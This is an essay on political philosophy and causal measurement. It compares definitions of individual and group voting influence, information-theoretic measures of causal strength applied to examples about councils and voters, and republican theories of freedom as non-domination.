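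A member of a reliable majority can have more influence than an outsider, but only if the majority is narrow. If white voters outnumbered black voters by one, every white voter would be pivotal and no black voter would be. With two million against one million, nobody is pivotal, so the difference in influence disappears. It would be odd if the minority's complaint also disappeared as the majority grew.

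### A minority member with more power

Ingham and Kolodny also give an example in which the power of numbers is reversed. Voter 1 belongs to a racial minority and voters 2 to 5 to the majority. Some proposals would benefit voter 1 at the expense of voters 4 and 5, who always vote against her. Voters 2 and 3 usually side with 4 and 5, but with probability p, which is below 1/2, the question is not framed in racial terms and they side with voter 1.

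In this example, voter 1 supports a proposal. With probability p, voters 2 and 3 vote yes and voters 4 and 5 vote no. Otherwise, all four vote no. Without backtracking, those probabilities stay the same whichever way voter 1 or voter 5 votes. The table gives the expected efficacy of each option, using the scores of 1, 3/4 and 3/5.

| | Expected efficacy | At p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 votes yes | p | 0.30 |
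| Voter 5 votes yes | ¾p | 0.225 |
| Voter 1 votes no | p + ⅗(1 − p) | 0.72 |
| Voter 5 votes no | ¾(1 − p) | 0.525 |

A yes from voter 1 is always worth more than a yes from voter 5. A no from her is worth more than a no from him if

p + ⅗(1 − p) > ¾(1 − p)

which simplifies to p > 3/23, or about 0.13. Above that point, each of her options is worth more than the same option for him, although he is on the winning side more often. If she opposes the proposal, the same argument applies with yes and no exchanged. Below 3/23 she does better on one option and he does better on the other, so neither is clearly ahead. Ingham and Kolodny show that a threshold like this exists for any measure that gives winning votes less credit as the majority grows, as long as they get some.

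The result is starker for influence, which counts only pivotal votes. Voter 1 is pivotal whenever voters 2 and 3 side with her, which happens with probability p. Voter 5 is never pivotal, because the other four always split three to one. Voter 1 therefore has more influence than voter 5 for any p above 0.

Backtracking changes the ranking. If voter 1 had voted no, we would suppose that the proposal was one that hurt her, and that most of the others had therefore voted yes. Each of her options is then worth p, and each of voter 5's is worth ¾(1 − p). When p is 0.3, these values are 0.3 and 0.525. Her options are worth more than his when p is above 3/7, so backtracking does not always favour the voter who has more people on his side.

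### Averaging over circumstances

Expected sensitivity averages a person's power over many circumstances while holding the circumstances fixed within each comparison. One argument for backtracking is that a measure of the power people have because of their place in society should not depend on the details of one particular vote, so perhaps we should let those details vary when we suppose that someone votes differently. Ingham and Kolodny reply that this confuses averaging over circumstances with changing them within a single comparison.

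Suppose 20 workers vote on a union, 11 yes votes are enough to pass the proposal, and the boss makes his threat half the time. With the threat, all 20 vote no, and if one worker had voted yes, the proposal would still have failed 19–1. Without the threat, all 20 vote yes, and if one worker had voted no, the proposal would still have passed 19–1. Each worker's influence is therefore 0 in both circumstances and 0 on average. Backtracking compares a worker's yes vote without the threat to her no vote with it, and the results differ because the threat changes everyone's votes.

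### Bolsheviks and other outnumbered people

If being outnumbered reduces people's power, a believer in political equality might have to compensate anyone with unpopular opinions. Abizadeh thinks it would be absurd to give libertarians or Bolsheviks extra votes. He therefore defines persistent minorities by their position in a social structure, such as one based on language, race, class or region, rather than by their preferences, because a member of a minority defined by preferences would no longer belong to it if those preferences changed.

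Ingham and Kolodny answer that we can pick out a group by its actual preferences and still ask what would have happened if those same people had wanted something else. Similarly, we can sensibly ask what would have happened if everyone in a class had scored above the median, as long as we mean the class's actual median.

The same backtracking reasoning applies to Bolsheviks. Suppose 1,000,000 people always vote as the party's leaders advise and 2,000,001 always vote the opposite way. If a Bolshevik had voted differently, the leaders must have given different advice, so the majority would have switched too and she would still have lost. A theory that compensates black voters because of such counterfactuals must also compensate the Bolshevik. The leaders themselves have a great deal of negative influence, since they could get any result they wanted by recommending the opposite.

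The minority doesn't have to be persistent either. If a singer is so popular for one day that a majority will vote however she suggests, a backtracking measure gives each of her fans the power of numbers for that day.

More generally, Ingham and Kolodny doubt that democracy requires equal voting power once we take actual preferences into account. Suppose three people always vote alike, and then one of them starts to think for himself. The other two still vote alike, so each is now pivotal half the time and he never is, like Ginsburg facing two colleagues who always agree. If political equality meant equal power of this kind, he would have a reason not to form his own opinions.

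### Abizadeh's later defence

Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, develops a theory on which power needs no causal role, though he does not discuss the 2023 article. His central example is a small business owner who cannot move because of family responsibilities. The government keeps taxes low because hundreds of other owners would leave if it raised them. Abizadeh accepts that the immobile owner's preference has no effect on the tax rate. But if the economy changed and all the owners came to want better schools, paid for by higher taxes, the government would raise taxes to keep the mobile owners, and the immobile owner would again get what he wanted.

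For Abizadeh, this is the difference between having power and merely benefiting. Someone who gets clean water from an old system that needs no maintenance is only a beneficiary, because he would still get water if he came to want kombucha. The business owner has power because his position in the economy makes taxes vary systematically with what he wants.

However, the example changes every owner's preference at once. If only the immobile owner came to want higher taxes, taxes would stay low. He therefore has no influence on the causal definition, much like the little brother at the cinema. If the brothers' tastes come from the same upbringing, the afternoon's activity also varies systematically with what the little brother wants. Abizadeh's theory then seems to give the little brother power over the choice, or at least leaves it unclear why his position in the family should count for less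 than the owner's position in the economy.

Abizadeh is entitled to use "power" for such cases, which differ from one-off good luck. An owner who shares the mobile owners' interests can expect policy to keep suiting him as those interests change. This helps predict who will do well, but it does not show that anything depends on what he in particular wants. Abizadeh suspects that resentment is inappropriate toward someone whose power comes only from sharing other people's preferences.

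### What can be said for backtracking

Backtracking is sometimes reasonable. Gallow (2022), *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, discusses a person standing on a roof with no safety net below. A friend says, "If you jumped, you would die." The person replies that he has no death wish, so if he jumped, there would be a net. Both remarks seem true because the friend holds fixed the missing net, while the person holds fixed his wish to live. We need the friend's reading to find out what jumping would cause.

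A pollster who learns that one white voter opposes white supremacy has some reason to expect that others do too. What the pollster should expect is a question about evidence, and the shared causes of people's preferences are relevant to it.

If determinism is true, the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe settle everything that happens, so you could have chosen differently only if the laws or that initial state had been different. Cian Dorr accepts that the initial state would have been different, so for him ordinary counterfactuals backtrack to the beginning of the universe. David Lewis preferred to posit a small "miracle", a violation of the actual laws, so that counterfactuals backtrack only into the very recent past.

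Gallow rejects both answers because our choices seem to have no effect on the laws or on the distant past. He illustrates the problem with backtracking using a bet. You are certain that the universe began in a particular state. Bet A pays $10 if it did and nothing otherwise, and bet B pays $1 if it did and $11 otherwise. You should obviously take A. But if the universe would have begun differently had you taken the other bet, then someone who takes A can reason that B would have paid $11, and someone who takes B can reason that A would have paid nothing. Causal decision theory, which recommends the act that would bring about the best expected result, then favours B. Gallow instead gives up a standard rule for drawing conclusions from several counterfactuals together, so that both the laws and the initial state can stay as they were.

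None of this is enough to defend the power of numbers. Even if a different vote would have required a different beginning of the universe, it doesn't follow that two million other people would have voted differently. Abizadeh's thesis requires a specific change in the past, in which the shared cause of everyone's preferences is different for all of them.

### Whether a joint change fits the complaint better

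Machover (2007), in *Discussion topic*, suspected that the usual concept of voting power is "too individualistic". In his example, five voters decide by majority and always split 5–0 or 4–1, so nobody is pivotal. He thought it absurd to conclude that the voters have no influence. Bovens and Beisbart show that if the first voter sways the other four, the second sways the remaining three, and so on, influence falls from 2/3 for the first to 0 for the last. But if a shared background produces all five votes, each voter's influence is 0, and we can see that the five together fully determine the outcome only if we change their preferences jointly.

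In the referendum, a joint change reveals a large inequality without rewriting the past. If all the white voters, or even just 500,001 of them, had opposed white supremacy, it would have failed. If all the black voters had supported it, it would still have passed, although there are almost twice as many of them.

But this is true of the losing side in any yes-or-no vote, because losers who come to agree with the winners only increase the majority. A persistent minority is special because this happens to it in every vote. In a town with shifting alliances, a group that loses the vote on a tram line may decide the vote on a library. The black voters' joint influence is still 0 when averaged over all the referendums.

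Considering a joint change in preferences can also support Abizadeh's case for federalism. French speakers who are always outvoted nationally have no joint influence over schools if the whole country decides, but they can have full joint influence in a province where they are the majority if that province decides instead. This argument doesn't depend on each French speaker having been less powerful than each English speaker.

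But the Bolsheviks' joint influence is 0 too, so a lack of joint influence can't be the black voters' whole complaint. Ingham and Kolodny suggest that group power may matter more in societies with a history of injustice between groups. They also mention two explanations that do not concern influence: the black voters never get what they want, and the policies oppress them. The oppression probably matters most. If the same 2,000,001 people outvoted the same 1,000,000 every year on the design of a postage stamp, the difference in joint influence would be just as large, but the complaint would be much weaker.

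## Measures of causal strength and specificity

So far, we have measured influence by how far an outcome moves, such as 10 km/h, or by whether a vote flips. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers of biology have developed more general measures of how strongly one variable affects another, many of them in bits, the unit of information. These measures can detect influence that doesn't show up in averages, but some give a high score to someone who never gets what she wants.

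Suppose a resident wants 0, 1, 2 or 3 new benches in a park, and each number is equally likely. The council considers nobody else's wishes and follows one of four rules:

| Rule | Benches if she wants 0, 1, 2 or 3 |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Halfway | 0, 0, 3, 3 |
| Top-only | 0, 0, 0, 3 |
| Reversed | 3, 2, 1, 0 |

Under the halfway rule, the outcome depends only on whether she wants at least two benches, and under the top-only rule, only on whether she wants three. Under the reversed rule, the council installs three minus the number she wants.

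### Average causal effect

The average causal effect is the change in the average outcome when an intervention switches the cause from one value to another. In the notation that Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, use for a cause with the values 0 and 1, it is

E(X | do(P = 1)) − E(X | do(P = 0))

Here P is the cause, X is the outcome, and "do" marks an intervention. E is the average over everything else that affects the outcome and varies from case to case. Since the resident's preference has four possible values, we have to choose which two to compare.

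| Change in what she wants | Exact | Halfway | Top-only | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 |

These figures are in benches, and their sign shows whether the outcome moves with her preference or against it. But the change from 0 to 3 has the same effect under the first three rules. Averaging the effects of the three single steps doesn't distinguish these rules either, because those effects always add up to the figure in the top row.

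The average can also hide an effect completely. Suppose that when the resident wants no benches, the council installs one or two with equal chance, and when she wants three, it installs three or none with equal chance. The average is 1.5 benches in both cases, so the average causal effect is 0, even though her preference determines which outcomes are possible.

Effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Suppose Iris and Jonas go on holiday together only if they both want the seaside or both want the mountains. Each is equally likely to want either, and their preferences are independent. Whether we set Iris's preference to the seaside or the mountains, they go with probability 1/2, so the average causal effect of her preference on whether they go is 0. Yet for any given preference of Jonas's, hers determines whether they go. Janzing and colleagues use a logic gate with the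 same structure, whose output depends on whether its two inputs differ, to argue that the average causal effect is not a satisfactory general measure of causal strength.

### Information under intervention

Information measures start from entropy, which is the uncertainty about a variable. If its values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

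A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. If the number of benches is equally likely to be any of four values, its entropy is 2 bits, and two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify it.

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, measure how specific a cause is by the mutual information between the effect and interventions on the cause. This is the uncertainty about the outcome, less the uncertainty that remains once we know what value an intervention has given the cause:

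I = H(X) − H(X | do(P))

The council's rules leave nothing to chance, so the second term is 0 and the measure equals the entropy of the outcome. Under the exact rule that is 2 bits. Under the halfway rule, none and three are equally likely, which gives 1 bit. Under the top-only rule, the council installs three benches with probability 1/4 and none with probability 3/4, so the measure is

¼ × log₂ 4 + ¾ × log₂(4/3) = 0.50 + 0.31 = 0.81 bits

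This is less than under the halfway rule because the outcome is easier to guess without knowing what she wants.

If the resident is equally likely to want none or three, the council that sometimes takes offence scores 1 bit, because we can always tell from her preference whether the number will be one of the middle two or one of the extremes. The measure therefore detects this effect, unlike the average causal effect. It does not detect Iris's influence, because her preference alone gives no information about whether the holiday will happen.

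Because the measure sets preferences by intervention, the little brother at the cinema scores 0 bits even if his tastes always match the leader's.

### A dial and a switch

The measure is meant to capture how finely a cause allows control over its effect, a difference between causes that Woodward described in 2010, building on Lewis's idea of influence. Weber's *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* compares a light dimmer, which can produce many levels of brightness, with an ordinary switch, which can produce only two. In Woodward's account, a cause is specific in this sense if it has many possible values, most of them lead to different effects, and it can produce most of the possible effects. Philosophers of biology became interested in specificity because it might explain why biologists treat DNA as a special kind of cause. Many changes in a DNA sequence produce a different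 protein, whereas removing an enzyme that a cell needs to make proteins just stops production.

*On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* (Bourrat 2019) discusses a radio with a power switch and a dial for eight stations. If every setting is equally likely, the dial scores 1.5 bits, because it selects one of eight stations (3 bits) but has an effect only when the power is on, which is half the time. The switch scores 1 bit. With four stations they would tie at 1 bit each, and with two the dial would score only 0.5 bits. A dial is therefore not always more specific than a switch by this measure, which depends on how many settings make a difference and how often.

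Political influence can work like a switch or a dial. A minister who can sign or reject a finished budget has a switch, and the official who sets the amounts has a dial. The official's preferences may affect the budget in many more ways than the minister's, but only if the minister signs.

Woodward also described a second kind of specificity, in which each cause has one effect and each effect has one cause. Smoking lacks it because it causes many diseases, and lung cancer lacks it because it has many causes. Bourrat applies the idea to the individual values of a cause and an effect, and measures departures from it by the variation of information:

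VI = H(X | do(P)) + H(P | X)

The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome when we know the preference, and the second is the uncertainty about the preference when we know the outcome. In both cases, we set preferences by intervention. VI is 0 under the exact rule, because each preference has its own outcome. Under the halfway rule it is 1 bit, because three benches could mean that she wanted two or three.

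Now suppose the council checks only whether she wants at least two benches, then tosses a coin to choose between two and three if she does, or between none and one if she doesn't. Her preference still gives 1 bit of information about the outcome, as under the halfway rule, but VI rises to 2 bits. The extra bit comes from the coin toss, which she can't influence.

### What a count of bits leaves out

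The reversed rule also scores 2 bits. An observer who knows what the resident wants can predict the number of benches perfectly, just as under the exact rule, but the resident always gets the wrong number, and gets the opposite extreme if she wants none or three. This reversal does show up in the average causal effect, which is negative.

The same problem arises for any one-to-one rule. There are 24 ways to match the four preferences with the four outcomes so that each outcome occurs once, and all of them score 2 bits. The resident always gets what she wants under only one of these rules, and she never gets it under nine of them.

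If the council reverses the resident's requests, she can get three by asking for none, just as the father gets his lawn mown by forbidding it. She cannot do this if the council finds out what she really wants and reverses that. Both cases score 2 bits, measured for her requests in the first and for her preferences in the second.

Bits don't measure the size of an effect either. If the halfway rule led to 300 benches instead of three, it would still score 1 bit, because the two outcomes would still be equally likely. A resident who can only move a bench between four spots has 2 bits of influence over its position, while one whose preference decides whether the town keeps its hospital has at most 1 bit. These figures are therefore a poor way to compare how much the two residents affect their town.

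### Which preferences the measure covers

The score also depends on which preferences we consider and how likely each one is. Griffiths and his colleagues point out that the specificity of a cause is not well defined without a probability distribution over its values. The table gives the results for several distributions.

| Preferences considered | Exact | Halfway | Top-only | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
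| 0, 1, 2 and 3, equally likely | 2 | 1 | 0.81 | 2 |
| 0 and 1, equally likely | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3, equally likely | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whichever distribution gives the highest score | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If we consider only the resident wanting zero benches or one, the halfway rule scores zero, because the council installs no benches in either case. She would seem to have no influence, although wanting two benches instead of one would have gotten her three. The problem of choosing a range of changes arises here too, but it is easier to overlook because a figure in bits does not include the range.

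The last row is the channel capacity, a term from communication theory. Janzing and colleagues describe mutual information as a measure of actual influence and capacity as a measure of potential influence. They prefer mutual information because capacity can depend on values that rarely or never occur, whose effects are hard to estimate from data. Such values can still matter, as with the national cap on speed limits that no mayor had tested.

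A dispute in biology shows how much a measure of specificity can depend on the distribution used. Fruit fly cells can splice the RNA copy of one gene in 38,016 ways, each of which can lead to a different protein. Weber reports that Griffiths and his colleagues counted the variation among neurons in a fly's brain and found a specificity of 15.2 bits for splicing and 0 for DNA. DNA scored 0 because they assumed it was the same in all the neurons, so it could not account for any difference between them. Weber objects that a measure based on actual variation depends too much on the population studied. But he also rejects counting everything that is physically possible, since that would include bizarre changes that no organism could undergo. He would count only changes that natural processes produce with non-negligible probability and that leave the rest of the organism working normally.

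Weber's standard, applied to preferences, would also count realistic changes of mind that don't appear in the records. For example, a resident who wants one bench might want two after her mother starts walking with a stick, even if no resident in the records has changed her mind.

Another common solution is to treat every value as equally likely. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) calls the result effective information and notes that it depends only on the causal mechanism, not on how often each value occurs in practice. But someone still has to list the values, and the list affects the score. Suppose the resident might also want four benches, and the council treats this like wanting three. Under the top-only rule, two of the five preferences now lead to benches, and the score rises from 0.81 to 0.97 bits, although she can't bring about anything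 new.

Effective information can also measure the joint effect of several causes. Iris's and Jonas's preferences each score 0 bits for whether they go on holiday, but together they score 1 bit. This differs from the joint influence of the unanimous sailing club, where no member could have changed the result alone. Iris can always change the result alone, but we can't predict in which direction unless we know what Jonas wants.

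### Information flow

To detect influence like Iris's, we have to take account of other people's preferences. We can do this with information flow, a measure that Ay and Polani (2006) define in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*. They compare the idea to tracking water in a river by adding a dye that does not occur there naturally. An intervention is like the dye because it is independent of everything else that might connect the cause and the effect.

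Without further conditions, the flow from a preference to an outcome is the mutual information under intervention. We can also intervene on other variables, calculate the flow for each of their values, and take the average. If we set Jonas's preference first, we can tell for certain from Iris's preference whether they will go, so the flow is 1 bit.

One of Ay and Polani's examples shows why records are not enough. Put in political terms, a mayor and her deputy both adopt their party's view, which is equally likely to be yes or no. In one town, the council follows the mayor. In another, it follows the mayor if the deputy agrees with her and tosses a coin if he doesn't. The two always agree, so the towns' records look identical. If we set the deputy's view from outside, the flow from the mayor to the decision is 1 bit in the first town. In the second, it is

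¾ × log₂(4/3) = 0.31 bits

because the deputy, if he had disagreed with her, would have left the decision to chance.

But setting other people's preferences can create a new problem. Suppose Iris has no view of her own about holidays and always adopts Jonas's. If we set his preference, we also fix hers, so the flow from her preference is 0. If Jonas adopts Iris's view instead, setting his preference leaves hers free to vary, and the flow is 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues object to this difference because the holiday depends on the two preferences in the same way in both cases.

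### Cutting a causal arrow

They propose measuring the strength of a single arrow in a causal diagram, where an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly affects. They think of the arrow as a wire that carries a message, and ask how much would change if someone cut it. For a preference and a decision, the procedure is:

1. Leave everyone's preferences as they are.
2. Disconnect one person's preference from the decision.
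3. Feed the decision a random preference instead, drawn with the same probabilities as hers but independently of everything else.
4. Compare the probabilities of all the possible cases before and after the cut.

The comparison uses relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = the sum of p × log₂(p/q) over all cases

where p is a case's probability before the cut and q its probability after it. If the cut makes no difference, p and q are equal and D is 0.

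Their example is a vaccine that older people are more likely to want but that works less well for them. Cutting the arrow from wanting the vaccine to infection would mean giving the same number of doses to people at random. The arrow's strength measures how much this would change the pattern of infections among people of each age who did and did not want a dose.

Under the exact rule for benches, the council always installs the number the resident wants. After the cut, it does so only a quarter of the time, so the arrow's strength is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The other rules' arrow strengths also match their mutual information, because the two measures are equal when the cause and the effect are the only variables.

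The two measures differ for Iris and Jonas, who now always agree. They go on holiday every time. If we replace Iris's preference with a random one, they go only half the time, so the arrow from her preference has a strength of 1 bit, regardless of who adopted whose view. This satisfies a condition that Janzing and colleagues call locality, which says that an arrow's strength may depend on how the effect responds to its direct causes and on how those causes vary together, but not on what caused them.

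Locality suits the question of whether a decision depends directly on a person's preference. It suits her total influence less well, because that includes how others respond to her. Suppose Jonas adopts whatever view Iris has. If she had wanted the mountains, he would have wanted them too, and they would still have gone on holiday. Her total influence over whether they go is therefore 0, even though the arrow strength is 1 bit. If she instead adopts his view, a change in her preference alone would have kept them at home.

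### Cutting several arrows at once

Arrow strength can also be measured for groups, but its value depends on how we replace the members' preferences. Suppose the eleven members of the sailing club always agree with each other and are equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal. If we replace one member's preference with a random one, the other ten still decide the vote, so the strength of that member's arrow is 0. If we replace all eleven preferences with independent random ones, the outcome matches the members' real preferences half the time, so the combined strength of their arrows is 1 bit.

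If we replace six members independently, the result changes only when all six random preferences differ from the real ones, which happens once in 64 times. The strength of their six arrows together is

log₂(64/63) = 0.02 bits

This score seems far too low for a group that could reverse any decision by changing its mind. It is low because Janzing and colleagues replace each preference independently of the others. If we replaced all six preferences together with the same members' views on another proposal, the result would change half the time and the score would be 1 bit.

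Janzing and colleagues have a reason not to replace preferences as a block. Suppose we replace both Iris's and Jonas's preferences with those of another couple who always agree. Iris and Jonas still go on holiday every time, so the two arrows together appear to have no strength, although each has a strength of 1 bit alone. This violates Janzing and colleagues' requirement that if a set of arrows has no strength, none of its members has any either. The requirement is sensible for deciding which arrows to leave out of a diagram, but replacing preferences as a block comes closer to measuring what a trade union could achieve by acting together.

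### When outcomes affect preferences in turn

Policies can change what people want, so a record of policies and preferences over many years can mix influence in both directions. Suppose a government tosses a coin each year to choose between two policies, and the public always comes to want the previous year's policy. Over ten years, the records of policies and preferences share 9 bits of information, even though the public has no influence on policy.

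*Directed Information* (2026) describes how to divide this total into the information that flows from the first series to the second and the information that flows back. In the example, 0 bits flow from opinion to policy and 9 bits from policy to opinion. The 9 bits are also the average gap between predicting policy from the opinions we observe and predicting it after we set those opinions by intervention.

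However, the division can miss influence when each side copies the other. Suppose the government adopts whatever the public wanted last year, and the public still comes to want last year's policy. This year's policy then matches the policy of two years ago. After the first two years, past policies fully predict each new one, so public opinion adds no information and the directed information stops growing. But changing what the public wants this year would still change next year's policy. Janzing and colleagues raise this objection against directed information and a similar measure, transfer entropy. In contrast, the strength of the arrow from each year's opinion to the next year's policy is 1 bit if both policies are equally common.

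Researchers may also be unsure which arrows exist. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which includes applications to social surveys, calculates arrow strength in many possible models and averages the results, giving more weight to more probable models. This accounts for the uncertainty, but reporting only the average can be misleading. An average of 0.5 bits might mean that opinion has a moderate effect on policy in every model, or that it has an effect of 1 bit in half of them and none in the rest.

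### Matching the measure to the question

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) recommends pairing every measure of causal influence with a question that is easy to interpret. It also suggests measuring the effects of particular values of a cause, since an overall figure can combine very different effects. Under the top-only rule, cutting the arrow has an effect of 2 bits when the resident wants three benches and 0.42 bits when she wants fewer. The overall figure of 0.81 bits is the weighted average of the two.

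For preferences, the main questions and measures match up as follows:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How far, and in which direction, does the outcome move if she wants this instead of that? | Average causal effect |
| How finely does her preference determine the outcome? | Mutual information under intervention |
| Does her preference matter once we fix what others want? | Information flow with their preferences set |
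| How much does the decision depend on the direct link from her preference? | Arrow strength |
| How finely could her preference determine the outcome at most? | Channel capacity |

The average causal effect comes closest to measuring influence as sensitivity, because it keeps both the size and the direction of the change. Where effects cancel out, as they do for Iris, we can calculate the average effect separately for each thing Jonas might want. The result is +1 in one case and −1 in the other, which is more informative than an overall average of 0 or a score of 1 bit.

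None of these measures shows where a preference came from. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) proposes a measure that partly does, by separating what a variable contributes itself from what it passes on from its own causes. In the town whose residents want a bypass only when the newspaper's owner wants one, the arrow from the residents to the council has a strength of 1 bit if he is equally likely to want it or not. The residents' own contribution is 0, because all the variation in what they want comes from him. If half of the residents' changes of mind had nothing to do with the newspaper, the residents would make a contribution of their own, even though the council would respond to them exactly as before.

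## Sensitivity that depends on someone else's goodwill

Suppose a slave has a kind master who lets him do as he likes. He spends ten hours a week on his garden because he wants to, and he would have spent twelve if he had wanted to. The outcome is fully sensitive to his preference, so on the causal definition he has as much influence over his gardening as a free man has. But he is not free, because his master could stop him at any time.

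Republican political theorists, whose tradition began in ancient Rome, conclude from such cases that freedom is non-domination, which means not being subject to a power that others can exercise at will. In *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, Ingham and Lovett (2019) quote the seventeenth-century republican Algernon Sidney, who thought that a man who serves "the best and gentlest man in the world" is still a slave. The philosopher Philip Pettit built a theory of democracy on this idea in *On the People's Terms* (2012).

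### Pettit's argument

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, reconstructs the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is unfree in a choice if someone else can interfere in it at will, however unlikely that is. A doorkeeper who leaves every door open, but could shut any of them, has this power over visitors.
2. A power to interfere does not make a person unfree if she controls how others use it. Suppose a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and asks her to return it only with a day's notice. When she makes him wait, she restricts his choice on his own terms.
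3. Another person's goodwill or moral principles do not give anyone control over that person. Only an outside check does, such as a penalty.
4. People therefore need a state whose laws check what others can do to them.
5. The state can itself interfere with anyone, so its citizens are unfree unless they control it.
6. Citizens control the state if they share equally in influence over it and would resist if it stopped responding to them, in the last resort by revolution.

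The argument depends most on the third premise. If a master's kindness gave his slave control, the slave would already be free. The friend with the key is a less clear case, because she could also refuse to hand it back. If only her affection keeps her from refusing, then by the third premise she dominates the drinker. The example works only if he has some power to counter her refusal, such as being able to break the lock.

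Estlund (2014), reviewing *On the People's Terms*, asks why a power to interfere should matter apart from the interference itself. Living under the threat of a deadly disease is bad mainly because the disease is bad, and an unused power to interfere might likewise be bad mainly because interference is bad. He suggests that domination differs from the disease threat because it is a relation between people that gives moral equals an unequal status.

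### Influence and control

For Pettit, influence is only one part of control. Estlund describes influence in Pettit's theory as the sensitivity of policy to citizens' preferences, choices and attitudes, which is close to the causal definition. According to Pettit, citizens control their government only if their influence also meets four conditions:

- Each citizen has a share in it.
- It does not depend on anyone else's will.
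- It is effective.
- It pushes the government in a direction that citizens find acceptable, or at least those citizens who are willing to live with others as equals.

A king who grants every petition because he enjoys being popular fails the second condition, since his subjects' influence lasts only as long as his enjoyment. A council that responds to complaints about parking by changing the charges at random fails the last condition. The charges would have been different without the complaints, but residents can't use complaints to get the charges they want. Pettit calls influence without direction "wayward".

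Pettit's conditions do not require elections. Simpson points out that a government could in principle work out what people want from their web searches and social media posts. It would meet the conditions if its method gave everyone equal influence and people were ready to resist any departure from it.

Estlund objects that citizens' joint control of a state does not give each of them individual control. In a large country, one person's votes and speeches almost never change a decision, so other people control the state's power over her. He calls this the problem of the wrong controller.

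Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, accepts that no citizen can turn the state's commands into her own. He asks instead whether a citizen who loses has good reason to think it was just bad luck. Suppose the government decides to build a prison near her home. The decision passes this test if a fair, properly working system would have produced it even if no official had anything against her. Meeting this test protects her from hostile officials but gives her no influence over where the prison goes.

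### The least sensitivity over the master's choices

A simple equation shows how the slave differs from a free man. Let s be the number of hours the slave wants to spend on his garden, m the number his master would choose for him, and g the weight, from 0 to 1, that the master gives to the slave's wishes. The outcome is

x = g × s + (1 − g) × m

If the master would choose two hours, the results are:

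| Weight on the slave's wishes (g) | Hours if he wants 10 | Hours if he wants 12 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The sensitivity of x to s equals g. The kind master chooses g = 1, so the slave's actual sensitivity is 1. But the master could choose any other weight, and the least sensitivity over all his choices is 0. We can write this worst case as

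W = the minimum of ∂x/∂s over all the values of g open to the master

For a free man whose hours nobody else can control, both the actual sensitivity and W are 1. If a law required the master to give the slave's wishes a weight of at least 0.6, W would be 0.6.

W is also 0 for the slave of a cruel master, whose life is much worse, so we need both figures. Actual sensitivity measures how far a slave gets his way now, and W measures how far he would still get it if his master's attitude changed.

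The master also has influence, though it is easy to miss. When g is 1, changing the number of hours he would choose has no effect, but changing his willingness to defer does. If he stopped deferring altogether, the slave's hours would fall from ten to two. If the master himself favoured ten hours, the slave's hours would stay at ten when he stopped deferring. W would still be 0, because the slave would get only ten hours even if the slave came to want twelve.

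### Which changes of heart to consider

Laws usually punish interference but don't make it impossible. A woman's flatmate could lock her in the house if he were willing to go to prison for it. If we count everything that other people could physically do, W is 0 for everybody, so the measure is useless.

Ingham and Lovett suppose that a person interferes if v, the value he places on stopping someone else from doing something, is greater than c, the burden he would bear by stopping her. For a slave owner, c may be only a walk across a hot lawn to give orders to the foreman, while for the flatmate it is a long prison sentence. They vary v, which describes the person's state of mind, and hold his external circumstances fixed.

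If v can take any value, some possible flatmate would accept prison to keep the woman at home, so nobody is free. Ingham and Lovett therefore leave out preferences that are "ignorable". A preference is ignorable if making it common knowledge that the person doesn't have it would change little in practice. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The woman already acts as if her flatmate would never accept prison to keep her at home, so this becoming common knowledge would change nothing. The slave, however, could stop flattering his master if it became common knowledge that the master would never interfere.

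Private confidence in someone's kindness is not enough to make a person free. Suppose a husband has a legal right to forbid his wife to take a job, and she is certain that he never would. Employers who don't know that he would let her work may not bother to recruit her, so she has less reason to train. If his attitude became common knowledge, she and the employers would behave differently. The possibility that he might object is therefore not ignorable, and she is unfree.

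The test awkwardly counts a slave as free if his master's kindness is already common knowledge, because nothing would change if people learned what they already know. Ingham and Lovett could reply that such common knowledge is rare, but Pettit's third premise rules out relying on goodwill even when everyone is sure of it.

Hidden power causes a similar problem. Pettit holds that a person can be unfree without knowing it. If a landlord is the only one who knows about a clause that lets him evict his tenant, nobody acts on it, and the test seems to count her as free. It may be simpler to report c itself, which is how strongly someone would have to want to interfere before he did. For the slave owner, c is tiny regardless of what anyone believes about him.

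### Whether groups make everyone unfree

Simpson argues that if protection that depends on other people's goodwill doesn't make someone free, nobody can be free. He imagines three masters, any two of whom could overpower a slave. In one version, the first master is ready to attack and the other two refuse. Either of them could cause an attack by changing her mind, so the slave depends on the goodwill of each. In another version, all three are kind. No single change of mind would lead to an attack, but two would. Simpson thinks the slave is still unfree, because he has a reason to keep the masters happy and only their kindness protects him.

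Everyone who lives among other people is in a similar position. Simpson's example is a Dalit, once called an "Untouchable", who draws water from a well that higher castes also use. Every villager now rejects the caste system, and the Dalit no longer thinks about the danger of being attacked. But only the villagers' convictions keep them from attacking him together, and by Pettit's third premise convictions are not enough. W is 0 even for presidents and generals if we vary the wills of any group that could overpower them.

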